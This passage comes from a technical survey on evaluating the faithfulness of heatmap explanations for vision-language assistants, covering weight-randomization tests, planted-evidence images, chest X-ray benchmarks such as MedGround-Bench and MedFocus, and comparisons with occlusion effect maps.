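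The tester also needs to know how much a map changes when nothing important has changed. A simple way to measure this is to add faint noise to the image and redraw the map with the trained weights. If the maps from before and after adding noise share only 15% of their top tokens, an overlap of 12% after randomizing the weights is little evidence that the map depends on them.

### What a pass and a failure mean

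A map fails if it hardly changes when the model's output changes completely. Such a map can't help explain what the model has learned or why it made a mistake. It may still contain information about the image or about the network's architecture, which shapes the output even of a network with random weights.

A pass means only that the map depends on the weights. The map can still mark the wrong regions. For example, a map of random noise generated with the weights as the seed would pass every version of the test, because any change to the weights would change the map completely. The degree of change among methods that pass has no clear meaning, for the reasons Binder and colleagues give.

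The test is therefore useful for rejecting methods before running slower tests. In the racket example, it can reject a map that outlines the racket regardless of the weights, but it can't determine whether a trained assistant used the racket or the court.

### Randomizing an assistant part by part

Nobody appears to have published a full cascade on an assistant of the LLaVA, Qwen-VL or InternVL type. Methods that failed on image classifiers may behave differently in a model with an encoder, a projector and a decoder, and methods that passed may do so as well. The test itself is easy to adapt:

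1. Record the trained assistant's answer, its target score and its map.
2. Randomize one part, either by drawing new weights from the distribution used before training or by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights realistic.
3. Feed the recorded answer back by teacher forcing and draw the map for the same tokens.
4. Compare the two maps, and also compare the probabilities the two models give to possible answers.
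5. Repeat with several sets of random weights.

Step 3 matters because a randomized decoder produces nonsense. If the tester let it generate a new answer, the new map would explain different words and could change for that reason alone. Log-probabilities work better than probabilities here because a random decoder with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of around 0.00003, so changes in probability become tiny.

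Randomizing the decoder, the projector and the encoder separately shows which part a map depends on. A cascade would first randomize the output matrix, which turns the decoder's last vector into token scores, and then continue down through the decoder, the projector and the encoder. The following table lists the changes to expect in each family of maps.

| Family of map | Output matrix randomized | Decoder layers randomized | Projector or encoder randomized |
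|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention and rollout | No change | Change, unless all the randomized layers lie above those the map uses | Change |
| Gradient-weighted attention, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients | Change | Change | Change |
| Relevance propagation | Change | Change | Change |
| Occlusion, RISE, Shapley values and mask search | Change | Change | Change |

Raw attention and rollout can't reflect changes to the output matrix because neither uses the target score. This is a limitation, since the output matrix helps determine whether the model answers "Yes" or "No". Some smaller models use one matrix both for reading tokens and for predicting them. The tester has to copy that matrix and randomize only the copy used for prediction, because randomizing the shared matrix would also scramble the question.

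The other entries list "change" without specifying how much. Both the encoder and the decoder of a typical assistant have skip connections around every layer, so randomizing a single layer may leave the answer nearly intact, as it did in ResNet-34. An unchanged map is correct in that case, but suspicious if the answer's probability has collapsed.

A single-matrix projector like the first LLaVA's needs similar care, because a large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between the vectors it multiplies. After randomization, racket patches would still differ from court patches, so some maps might still outline the racket even though the decoder could no longer interpret either kind of patch. In Qwen3-VL, the tester must also randomize the modules that feed image features directly into the decoder.

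A cascade with eight steps, run on 100 images with three sets of random weights, requires 2,400 maps. At the speeds Chen and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5 captions, this would take 10 hours with LLaVA-CAM and 172 hours with EAGLE. For the slower methods, it makes sense to start with full randomization and run the cascade only if that result is unclear.

### Maps driven by position

A map can depend on the weights and still mostly reflect a token's position in the sequence. The READ study by Trędowicz and colleagues provides good evidence of this, though for video classifiers that take no text. Their VideoMamba models process a video's tokens one after another in both directions. In the backward direction, the first frame comes last, just before the classifier reads out its result, so its contribution has had the least time to fade.

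Over nine combinations of model and dataset, randomizing all the weights left an absolute correlation below 0.1 between the old and new maps for READ, Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and MambaLRP (a form of relevance propagation). Two controls, a fixed spot in the centre and a fixed random map, kept a correlation of 1.00 because they use neither the weights nor the target class.

All three methods passed, but Layer-CAM and MambaLRP strongly favoured the first frame. With the medium-sized of the three models on Kinetics-400, a set of human-action videos, Layer-CAM gave that frame the highest score in 86.7% of clips, MambaLRP in 67.0% and READ in 28.0%, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. The first frame may sometimes deserve the highest score, so the researchers also used 40 clips of pure noise. On models trained on Something-Something v2, a set of videos of people handling objects,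 the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the clip was −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ. The noise contained no event that could make early frames more important, so MambaLRP's preference for them must come from the model's structure or weights.

An assistant's decoder also reads visual tokens in a fixed order, usually row by row, and attention sinks may appear at the same positions in many images. Random weights would probably remove a learned sink, so a raw attention map dominated by sinks could pass the weight test easily. A tester can check for these position effects by averaging the maps of a few hundred unrelated images. If single maps correlate strongly with this average, they mostly show position. The tester can also mirror the photograph. If the question doesn't mention left or right, the highlighted region should move to the other side with the object.

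Trędowicz and colleagues also kept the weights fixed and changed the target class, which is the closest they come to asking for a different answer. Using the medium-sized model on Something-Something v2, they compared the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up and, separately, with the map for a random class.

| Method | Correlation with runner-up map | Correlation with random-class map |
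|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MambaLRP | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| READ | 0.45 | −0.03 |

Layer-CAM produces similar maps whichever class it explains. MambaLRP seems equally insensitive when the target is switched to the runner-up class, but not when it is switched to a random class. The runner-up is often a similar action that may depend on the same hands and objects, so a high correlation between the two maps can be correct. A random class is therefore better for detecting maps that ignore the target.

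Changing an assistant's target answer from "Yes" to "No" isn't a useful version of this check if the target score is the margin between the two. The margin for "No" is the negative of the margin for "Yes", so gradient and occlusion maps only switch sign. Open questions avoid this problem. For "What is the player holding?", the tester can compare the maps for "racket" and "towel" without changing the image or the question.

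### Swapping the image or the question

Two easier tests leave the weights unchanged. In an image swap, the tester asks the same question about a different picture. If the map still highlights the same area, it must depend on position or on the text. *AnswerMap* includes swapped-image and blank-image controls. The two pictures should have different layouts, because two photographs of tennis players in the centre of a court may rightly produce similar maps.

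In a question swap, the tester keeps the picture and changes the question, for example from "Is there a tennis racket?" to "What colour are the player's shoes?" The map should move from the racket to the shoes if the assistant uses the shoes to answer. Yona and Greenfeld's two-task experiments were similar but required training a separate network for each task, whereas an assistant can switch tasks when the tester changes a few words.

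A question swap can mislead if both questions depend on the same evidence. "Is there a racket?" and "Is this a tennis match?" may both depend on the court, and a faithful map would then hardly change. Safer pairs ask about two different objects, where hiding either object lowers the score for its own question and barely affects the other. Rewording the same question gives a baseline. Suppose the top-10% overlap between two maps is 0.80 after rewording, 0.76 after switching the question from the racket to the shoes, and 0.12 after an image swap. The map then depends heavily on the image but very little on the question.

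The swaps can't replace the weight test. The table shows how four artificial maps that never use the assistant would respond to each change.

| Map | New weights | New image | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spot in the centre | Same | Same | Same |
| Edge detector | Same | Changes | Same |
| Separate detector that marks the object named in the question | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Fresh random noise | Changes | Changes | Changes |

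The separate detector would produce very plausible maps and pass the image and question swaps, failing only the weight test. Random noise would pass all three tests, but the tester can detect it by drawing each map twice with the same weights, image and question, because the two noise maps will agree no better than chance.

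## Images whose decisive region is known in advance

Randomization can expose a map that doesn't depend on the model, but a map that passes may still mark the wrong region. To check the region, a tester needs images where the region the model's answer depends on is already known. The tester can build images with the evidence planted in a chosen spot, or take real images on which experts have marked regions and keep only those where an edit shows that the model's answer depends on the marked region.

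### Rendered scenes

For *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes of simple 3D shapes on a grey surface. Each scene has 3 to 10 objects that differ in colour, material, size and shape. The rendering program records which pixels belong to each object. A single object determines the answer to 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparison or spatial relations. These have no single correct list of relevant objects, so each comes with several masks, from strict to loose.

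Two measures compare a map with a mask. If R_p is the map's value at pixel p and K is the number of pixels in the mask, then

Mass accuracy = (sum of R_p inside the mask) / (sum of R_p over the whole image)

Rank accuracy = (number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask) / K

Arras and colleagues chose not to use the more common intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area two regions share by the area they cover together. IoU is higher for maps that fill the whole object, although a network may need only part of it.

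The model tested was a Relation Network, a small model that combines image features with an encoded question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and only maps for correct answers were tested. Relevance propagation had a mass accuracy of 0.85, integrated gradients 0.71, guided backpropagation 0.58, plain gradients 0.49 and Grad-CAM 0.09. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the settings that worked best for each method on the same questions. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 when it started from a black image instead of the mean colour.

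This ranking conflicts with the parameter randomization test, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomization is too far removed from the actual prediction to compare methods well. But both results can be correct, because Yona and Greenfeld's two-object images showed that guided backpropagation can find the relevant object in a trained network even though it fails the randomization test on ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM scored low partly because it computes a coarse map in a late layer and then enlarges it. Its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target object covered at least 1,000 pixels.

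The test assumes that the network used the target object. This is hard to doubt for questions about colour, because the colour is visible only on the object, and a network that is nearly always right can't be guessing among eight colours. On these questions, relevance propagation scored 0.87 and Grad-CAM scored 0.09, similar to their overall scores. For questions about shape, the network could also use an object's shadow, which the masks leave out. The network must also distinguish the target from the other objects, so a faithful map may give those objects some weight. Relevance propagation put 85% of its total on the target and 11% on other objects, which isn't necessarily an error.

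### A word hidden in a grid of patches

Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, plant evidence for models that process images as patches. They choose the size of each image so that its grid lines up with the model's own, which keeps the planted patch from straddling two visual tokens. The images come in four levels:

- **Patch:** every patch is white except for one black patch.
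- **Single word:** one patch contains a word and the others are empty.
- **Multiple words:** one patch contains the target word and all the others contain a different word.
- **Text:** the target word sits among filler text.

A word sometimes needs several patches to be readable, and then each of them counts as planted. If s_j is the map's value for patch j, the four measures are:

- Hit: 1 if the highest-scoring patch is a planted one, otherwise 0.
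- Score: the average of s_j over the planted patches.
- Rank: the share of all patches that score higher than the best planted patch.
- Distance: the distance from the highest-scoring patch to the nearest planted patch, divided by the grid's diagonal.

Suppose the planted patch in a 4 × 4 grid has the second-highest value and is next to the patch with the highest. The hit is 0, the rank is 1/16 = 0.06 and the distance is 1/√18 = 0.24. The map misses by the hit measure but is nearly right by rank. The score is the hardest of the four measures to interpret because each model has its own scale of values.

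Zimmermann and Boussard tested ColPali, ColQwen and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3. Only Gemma-3 is an assistant, since ColPali and ColQwen are retrieval models, which find document pages matching a search query but don't write answers. For all three, the map showed the cosine similarity between a query word's vector and each patch's vector.

ColPali's map never hit the black patch in any position. Zimmermann and Boussard point out that the patch still tended to rank near the top, but its rank varied from 0.01 to 0.98 depending on its position, so in the worst position nearly every other patch scored higher. A ring of patches near the bottom-left corner behaved differently from the rest, and they traced this to a fault in ColPali's image embeddings. ColQwen's map hit the black patch every time in some positions and never in others, and it was also biased towards the bottom left.

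ColPali and ColQwen had more hits and closer misses on text-rich images, which most resemble the pages they were trained on, while Gemma-3 did best on single words. In the multiple-word images, a distractor related in meaning to the target worsened the average rank by 0.03 for ColPali and 0.09 for ColQwen, but improved it by 0.14 for Gemma-3. Zimmermann and Boussard suggest that retrieval training encourages word-by-word matching and so makes related words more confusing. This could explain why related distractors did less harm to Gemma-3's results, but not why they improved them.

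### When a planted word counts as evidence

A miss can mean that the map is wrong or that the model didn't use the planted patch. ColPali shows how hard it can be to tell. It scores a page d for a query q as

match(q, d) = Σ_i max_j ⟨q_i, d_j⟩

where q_i is the vector of the i-th query token and d_j the vector of patch j. For each query token, only the best-matching patch vector counts. With vectors of equal length, that is also the highest-scoring patch on the similarity map. When the map misses the black patch, it may therefore be showing correctly that ColPali matched the query to some other patch. That patch's vector may in turn carry information from the black patch.

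In Gemma-3, these similarities don't determine the answer, and the test doesn't check whether the model could read the planted word. A poor map is therefore weak evidence against the method that produced it, because the word may not have influenced the answer.

If a tester puts a random word in an image, asks an assistant what the image says and gets that word back, the answer almost certainly came from the region containing the word. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) uses a similar task, in which a model has to give the coordinates of the one red cell in a 24 × 24 grid. A random guess would be right once in 576 attempts. The paper shows attention maps from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL beside right and wrong answers, but only the maps beside right answers can serve as test cases. The paper also fine-tunes models to direct their attention to the target. The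 maps look much better afterwards, but the training aimed for this, so the improvement doesn't show that the answer depends on the attention.

The check is stronger if the tester makes a second version of the image, with the planted word changed or the red cell moved, and asks the question again. If the answer changes to match, it depends on the planted region. The program draws both versions, so nothing else in the picture changes and the tester doesn't have to fill in a masked region.

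The weakness of such images is their simplicity. An edge detector would also find a single word on a white page, so only the levels with distractors can distinguish a real explanation from edge detection. A method that finds a word in a tidy grid may still fail to find a racket in a crowded photograph.

### Three filters for chest X-rays

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, start from real images instead. They take 6,170 questions from three collections of chest X-rays that come with boxes around the relevant region: Chest ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. Each question has the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" The finding is always present, so the right answer is always yes.

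A box of this kind shows where an expert would look, which may differ from what the model used. Xiong and colleagues therefore keep a question for a given model only if it passes three filters:

1. The model answers correctly.
2. When an image editor removes the finding from the boxed region, the answer flips to no.
3. When the editor changes everything outside the box, the answer stays the same. They try this twice, once with the instruction to remove the same finding and once with the instruction to remove every abnormality.

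The second filter connects the box to the model's answer. The third guards against a model that changes its answer after any edit. The resulting set is called MedGround-Bench.

The edits come from a diffusion model trained on about 488,000 chest X-rays and described in *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The model replaces a finding with plausible healthy tissue, which avoids the unnatural look of a black square. The user draws an edit mask around the part to change and can add a keep mask around parts that must stay the same. The model may slightly change anything outside both masks to keep the picture consistent. Xiong and colleagues use the box as the edit mask and mention no keep mask, so a flipped answer could partly reflect changes outside the box. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that they can't rule out unwanted changes, and they discard edits that match the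 requested change poorly.

Their experiments also show how an edit could flip an answer for the wrong reason. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain, so the disease and the drain appear together in many collections. Pérez-García and colleagues removed the pneumothorax from X-rays but protected the drain with a keep mask. A classifier trained on such a collection correctly classified 93.3% of ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, because it mostly detected drains. If the edit had also erased the drain, the classifier's answer would probably have flipped, and the image would have passed the second filter. If the drain lay inside the box, the box would still have been necessary, but a map that marked the diseased part of the lung would have been wrong.

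A tester can check what an edit changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does this for edited images used to test written explanations. It outlines the target object with a detector and a segmentation model, then requires enough change inside the outline and little outside. The same check would make the X-ray filters more reliable, although it wouldn't detect that an edit had removed a drain inside the outline.

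### How few questions survive

Xiong and colleagues applied the filters to six models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of Gemma-3, and two versions of MedGemma, a medical variant of Gemma. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The filters kept 3,940 samples, 1,880 direct and 2,060 with reasoning, or about 5% of all combinations of model, question and mode.

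Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost the most questions. It answered 75.3% of them wrongly in direct mode, and another 22.4% failed one of the two editing filters, which left 142 of 6,170 questions (2.3%). MedGemma-4B had 9.1% left.

A question can fail an editing filter even when the model used the right evidence. Gemma-3-4B answered 84.7% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3.0% of the questions survived filtering. The model may tend to say yes whatever the image shows, or the editor may have left traces of the finding, or a background edit may have changed the answer. The published figures combine the two editing filters, so readers can't tell these explanations apart.

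### Eleven methods and a box around the whole image

Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 explanation methods and their own, MedFocus, on the surviving samples. To compare a heatmap with the reference boxes, they kept roughly the top 10% of its pixels, drew a tight box around each connected group and measured how much these boxes overlapped with the reference boxes. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the reference boxes, and recall is the share of the reference boxes that the method marked. The table gives percentages for MedFocus and eight of the 11 other methods in direct mode.

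| Method | ImaGenome IoU | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | VinDr-CXR IoU | PadChest-GR IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 64.65 | 80.06 | 14.86 | 33.02 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| Model names the region, MedSAM outlines it | 37.62 | 46.62 | 74.64 | 8.33 | 21.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
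| RISE | 19.17 | 50.35 | 24.18 | 10.14 | 16.80 |
| Raw attention, best head | 15.87 | 48.17 | 19.12 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 46.39 | 13.45 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 2.77 |

Gradient-weighted attention looks like the best of the existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. But its recall is almost 100%, and its IoU equals its precision. This is what happens when a method marks nearly the whole image. If M is the marked area and G the reference area, then

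IoU = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

When M is the entire image, the intersection is G and the union is the image, so IoU is the share of the image that G covers. The row therefore gives the score of a box around the whole image, which is about 39% on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDr-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR. None of the other existing methods scores higher than this uninformative box on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR.

The heatmap may be less diffuse than such a box suggests. A thin connected line between opposite corners of an image covers few pixels, but its tight bounding box contains the whole image. Xiong and colleagues also chose the layer for this method by its average IoU on 144 separate tuning questions, which may have favoured layers that produce very large boxes.

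The fixed threshold has the opposite effect on methods with compact highlights, limiting the scores they can reach. The reference area covers about 39% of an average ImaGenome picture, so a map reduced to its top 10% of pixels can reach an IoU of only about 10/39, or 26%, even if all those pixels lie inside the reference area. Drawing boxes around the pixels raises this limit somewhat, but these methods are still at a disadvantage.

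Xiong and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold by tuning it for three methods, separately for each model. Averaged over all direct samples, IoU rose from 13.24% to 26.40% for integrated gradients, from 14.01% to 25.29% for raw attention and from 20.41% to 25.84% for occlusion. Integrated gradients went from last of the three to first. Xiong and colleagues emphasize that all three remain well below MedFocus, at 37.93%. They are also no better than a box around the whole image, which would score about 26.3% on the same samples:

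(804 × 39.24 + 433 × 7.73 + 643 × 22.73) / 1,880 ≈ 26.3

Here 804, 433 and 643 are the numbers of direct samples from ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR.

The size of the marked area strongly affects IoU, as Grad-CAM's results show. Xiong and colleagues repeated the test with a seventh model, Lingshu-7B. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM's precision was 42%, close to the 45% in the main comparison, but its recall was 11% instead of 81%, and its IoU was 9% instead of 34%.

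The mass accuracy that Arras and colleagues used would suit these boxes better than IoU. Suppose the answer depends on a shadow that covers 5% of the image and lies inside a reference box that covers 39%. A map that marks only the shadow has an IoU of 5/39, or 13%, while a box around the whole image has an IoU of 39%. By mass accuracy, the first scores 100% and the second 39%. Mass accuracy also needs no threshold, but a map that highlights a single pixel inside the box would score 100% too, so it would have to be reported with a second measure, such as the effect of hiding the highlighted area.

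### The case for MedFocus

MedFocus is a form of occlusion that hides anatomical regions instead of small squares. It uses 11 regions, including each lung, the heart's outline and the collarbones, and four left-right pairs such as both lungs together. To locate them, it matches the image to a normal X-ray with known regions and refines the outlines with MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images. It then blacks out the box around each region or pair c in turn and rescores the original answer y by teacher forcing:

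Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p(y_t | original image) − log p(y_t | image without c))

MedFocus marks the region or pair with the largest Δ_c. If exp(−Δ_c) is at least 0.75 for every region and pair, it marks the whole image, on the grounds that no single region drives the answer. Marking the whole image also earns IoU credit, especially where the reference boxes are large.

MedFocus has a further advantage on ImaGenome because its list of regions comes from that dataset. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* that the dataset's boxes mark anatomical locations and that findings are labels attached to those locations. The reference box for a shadow in the right lung is therefore the box around the right lung. When MedFocus selects that lung, its region nearly matches the reference box, while a heatmap that marks only the shadow has low recall.

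The reference boxes also cover at least one lung in 767 of the 804 direct ImaGenome samples. The comparison doesn't include a control that marks both lungs in every image regardless of the model, so we can't tell how much of MedFocus's 54% comes from measuring the model and how much from prior knowledge of where lungs are.

*VinDr-CXR* (2020) describes a dataset in which radiologists drew a box around each finding itself. On this dataset, MedFocus's lead over ordinary occlusion nearly disappears, with an IoU of 14.86% compared with 13.62%. Occlusion is also more precise, at 22% compared with 16%. Xiong and colleagues show one cause in their own examples, where MedFocus marks whole lungs when the finding is a small nodule. They attribute this to the list of regions, which could include smaller ones.

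The shared list doesn't account for all of MedFocus's success. MedFocus beats a whole-image box by ten percentage points on PadChest-GR and scores almost twice as high as one on VinDr-CXR. It seems to locate the general area fairly well, at least in models with some knowledge of X-rays. On ImaGenome, its IoU was 60% for MedGemma-1.5-4B but 39% for Gemma-3-4B, which is about the average for a whole-image box. The two MedGemma models supply 1,035 of the 1,880 direct samples, so the overall averages mostly reflect them.

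Xiong and colleagues also compared blacking out the chosen region with blacking out an equally large area elsewhere. On a subset of the direct samples, the probability of the original answer averaged 0.22 with the chosen region hidden and 0.57 with the other area hidden. This shows that the location of the blacked-out area matters as well as its presence. The comparison isn't an independent test of MedFocus, however, because MedFocus selected that region for having the largest effect under the same kind of masking.

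### What a flipped answer leaves open

A flipped answer proves that something inside the box was necessary under this particular edit, but not that every part of the box mattered. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also rely on evidence elsewhere in the image, and that a retained box isn't a complete account of what the model used.

The third filter doesn't exclude such evidence because it records only whether the answer changes. Suppose the model favors "Yes" over "No" by a margin of 2.0 on the original image. Removing the finding lowers the margin by 2.5, so the answer changes to "No". Changing the background instead lowers it by 1.5, to 0.5, so the answer stays "Yes". The image passes all three filters even though the background had more than half as much effect as the finding. A faithful map would give the background considerable weight, and the benchmark would count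 that weight as an error. Testers could identify these cases by recording the margin after each edit, then keep only images where the background has little effect.

The filters also select an unusual set of images. If a finding is visible in two places and the box covers only one, removing it from the box may not flip the answer, so the image is excluded. The same can happen when the evidence is spread over the whole picture. Doctors recognize an enlarged heart partly by comparing its width with the chest's, and Xiong and colleagues note that the filters may exclude cues like this. In most of the remaining images, one marked area decides the answer, so they are probably easier to explain with a region map than the average image.

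The marked areas also tend to be large. Among the ImaGenome questions, 27.8% had more than two annotated regions before filtering and 44.7% afterwards, while the share with a single region fell from 37.1% to 20.3%. A larger edit removes more evidence and is more likely to flip the answer. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus agreed better with the reference boxes on questions that passed the filters than on rejected ones, and they take this as a sign that the filters work. Larger boxes could explain part of this difference, because they are easier to overlap with.

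Each model is scored on its own set of surviving examples, so the scores are safer for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models. They also don't cover wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got three quarters of the direct questions wrong, and a doctor would especially need a faithful map when checking a wrong answer.

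## Comparing heatmaps with the effect of hiding each region

An occlusion effect map records how the target score changes when a tester hides each patch in turn. Testers can make one for any image and any answer, whereas images with a known decisive region are scarce and the chest X-ray filters discard every wrong answer. Deletion curves also hide patches, but each curve follows the order of one heatmap. An occlusion effect map doesn't depend on a heatmap, so testers can use the same map to evaluate many explanation methods.

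### Drawing and comparing the maps

For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. Record the margin m(I) for the intact image, which is the log-probability of the given answer minus that of the other answer.
2. Replace patch r with a fill, encode the image again and record the new margin, m(I ∖ r).
3. Compute the effect δ_r = m(I) − m(I ∖ r), and restore the patch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every patch.
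5. Rank the patches by effect and by heatmap score, and compute Spearman's rank correlation.

If no patches are tied, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d_r² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of patches and d_r is the difference between the two ranks of patch r. A 16 × 16 grid takes 257 passes through the model, including one for the intact image.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists three choices that affect these tests: the patch size, what fills the hidden patches, and whether to score the predicted class or the correct one. The choice of score matters most when the model is wrong. If an assistant wrongly answers "No", scoring "Yes" instead reverses the sign of every effect, and so of the correlation. A tester who wants to explain the model's answer has to score that answer.

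### Signed and absolute effects

A positive δ means that the patch supported the answer, since hiding it lowered the margin, and a negative δ means that the patch counted against it. The signed version of the test keeps this distinction, while the absolute version ranks patches by |δ|, which measures only how much each patch mattered.

The following example uses invented effects for the answer "Yes" to the question "Is there a tennis racket?" The photograph also shows a shuttlecock, so the racket is more likely to be for badminton.

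| Patch | Heatmap rank | Effect δ | Rank by signed effect | Rank by absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shuttlecock | 2 | −0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| Court | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sky | 4 | 0.0 | 3 | 4 |

The heatmap has a correlation of 0.4 with the signed effects and 1 with the absolute effects. It accurately shows how much each region influences the answer, in either direction, but would mislead a reader who took it to show support for "Yes".

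Raw attention has no negative values and doesn't use the target score, so it can't distinguish regions that raise the score from regions that lower it. Comparing it with the absolute effect of hiding each region is therefore fairer, although any disturbance from the fill then counts as influence. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation give signed scores, which a tester can compare with signed effects.

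### What the correlation leaves out

Rank correlation ignores the size of the values. Suppose the effects of hiding four patches are 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, and the patches' shares of the attention are 0.2503, 0.2501, 0.2499 and 0.2497. The correlation is a perfect 1, although hiding any of the patches hardly changes the answer and the attention is nearly uniform. When both maps are this flat, their order may reflect rounding, noise or a shared bias towards the centre of the picture. The correlation is therefore meaningful only if the tester also reports the size of the effects, for example the largest |δ| and the change in margin for a blank image.

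Even a very good heatmap can have a low correlation if only a few patches matter. Suppose a fraction q of the patches affects the answer and the measured effects of the others are just noise. A heatmap that puts all the influential patches first can't predict the order of the rest, so its expected correlation is only about

ρ ≈ 3q(1 − q)

If a heatmap ranks the influential patches first but is otherwise unrelated to the effect of hiding each patch, the expected rank correlation between the two is only 0.11 when 10 of 256 patches matter, and 0.56 when a quarter of them do. The remaining patches can even make the overall correlation negative. With 10 influential patches ranked first, a correlation of −0.24 among the other 246 gives −0.10 overall. A tester should therefore also report the average effect of hiding each patch in the heatmap's top tenth, which shows whether the brightest part of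 the map matters.

The measures used to judge heatmaps may also be unreliable. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*) applied reliability measures from psychological testing to several heatmap scores and found that the scores could be too inconsistent to rank methods reliably. For occlusion effect maps, a tester can make the map twice, filling the hidden regions differently each time, and correlate the two versions. If they correlate at only 0.25, a heatmap that perfectly matched what they share would have a correlation of about √0.25 = 0.5 with either one.

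Duplicated evidence is a harder problem because more careful measurement doesn't solve it. In the earlier photograph with two rackets, hiding one racket lowers the probability of "Yes" by only 0.02, and hiding one court region lowers it by 0.01. The occlusion effect map is almost flat, even though either racket alone is nearly enough for the answer. Hiding larger blocks helps only if the duplicates are close together. The small losses that Lan and colleagues measured after dropping three quarters of the visual tokens suggest that such duplication may be common.

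### Attention and occlusion in medical assistants

Sadanandan and Behzadan used this measure in *Attention Without Grounding*, a study of heatmaps for chest X-rays. They tested four families of assistant: MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, and CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist. Their controls were two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50.

The researchers tested MedGemma in its base form and in two versions fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The "targeted" version changed layers 15 to 19, and the "full" version changed all 34 layers. The fine-tuning comes from an earlier paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), in which rewording the question changed 14.6% of answers before fine-tuning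 and 4.4% after. With these versions, the researchers could check whether a more consistent model also has more faithful heatmaps.

The study has three parts, or axes:

- Overlap with radiologists' boxes on 637 PadChest questions, compared with boxes that were shifted, placed far away or given a random size.
- Agreement with radiologists' pixel-level outlines on 643 examples from another dataset, CheXlocalize.
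- Correlation with an occlusion effect map, drawn with a grey fill on a 16 × 16 grid, or 8 × 8 for Qwen3-VL.

The box test averaged attention over all heads in layers 10 to 20 and kept the top 10% of patches. In the base MedGemma, these patches covered 3.7% of the true box, 4.2% of the shifted box, 5.2% of the faraway box and 4.8% of the randomly sized one. The true box did no better than the controls, but it wasn't clearly worse than all of them, because its difference from the shifted box is within the margin of error. Both fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern, as did nine different groups of layers.

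If coverage means the share of a box that the selected patches fill, a random tenth of the patches would cover about 10% of any box. All four values are well below that, so the patches with the most attention seem to lie mostly outside both the radiologists' boxes and the control boxes.

The next table gives the correlations between raw attention and the signed effects on PadChest. The last two columns show how much of each map's total lies inside the radiologist's box.

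| Model | Correlation | 95% interval | Occlusion effect in the box | Attention in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, targeted LoRA | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, full LoRA | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

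The intervals exclude zero, but a correlation of −0.1 means that one ranking explains only about 1% of the variation in the other. The safest reading is that attention carries almost no information about which patches affect the answer. Greater consistency didn't improve the correlation, and the full LoRA version has the most negative one of the three MedGemma models in the table. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained on 12,000 examples instead of 500, the correlation was −0.115 for the targeted version and −0.145 for the full one.

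### The positive result for LLaVA-RAD

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but Sadanandan and Behzadan don't count it as a success. They report that the model gives the same answer with and without the image 99.1% of the time, so in their view its attention matches an effect map that is nearly empty.

That explanation is plausible. They attribute the 99.1% to companion work, including *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of reworded X-ray questions. Its tables of text-only agreement give values from 61.5% to 88.9% for two MedGemma models and CheXagent, depending on the model and the type of question, but they don't include LLaVA-RAD. *PSF-Med* does report that LLaVA-RAD has an extreme tendency to answer "Yes" on PadChest, the dataset behind the correlation of +0.137. A model that says "Yes" to almost everything would also keep its answers without the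 image.

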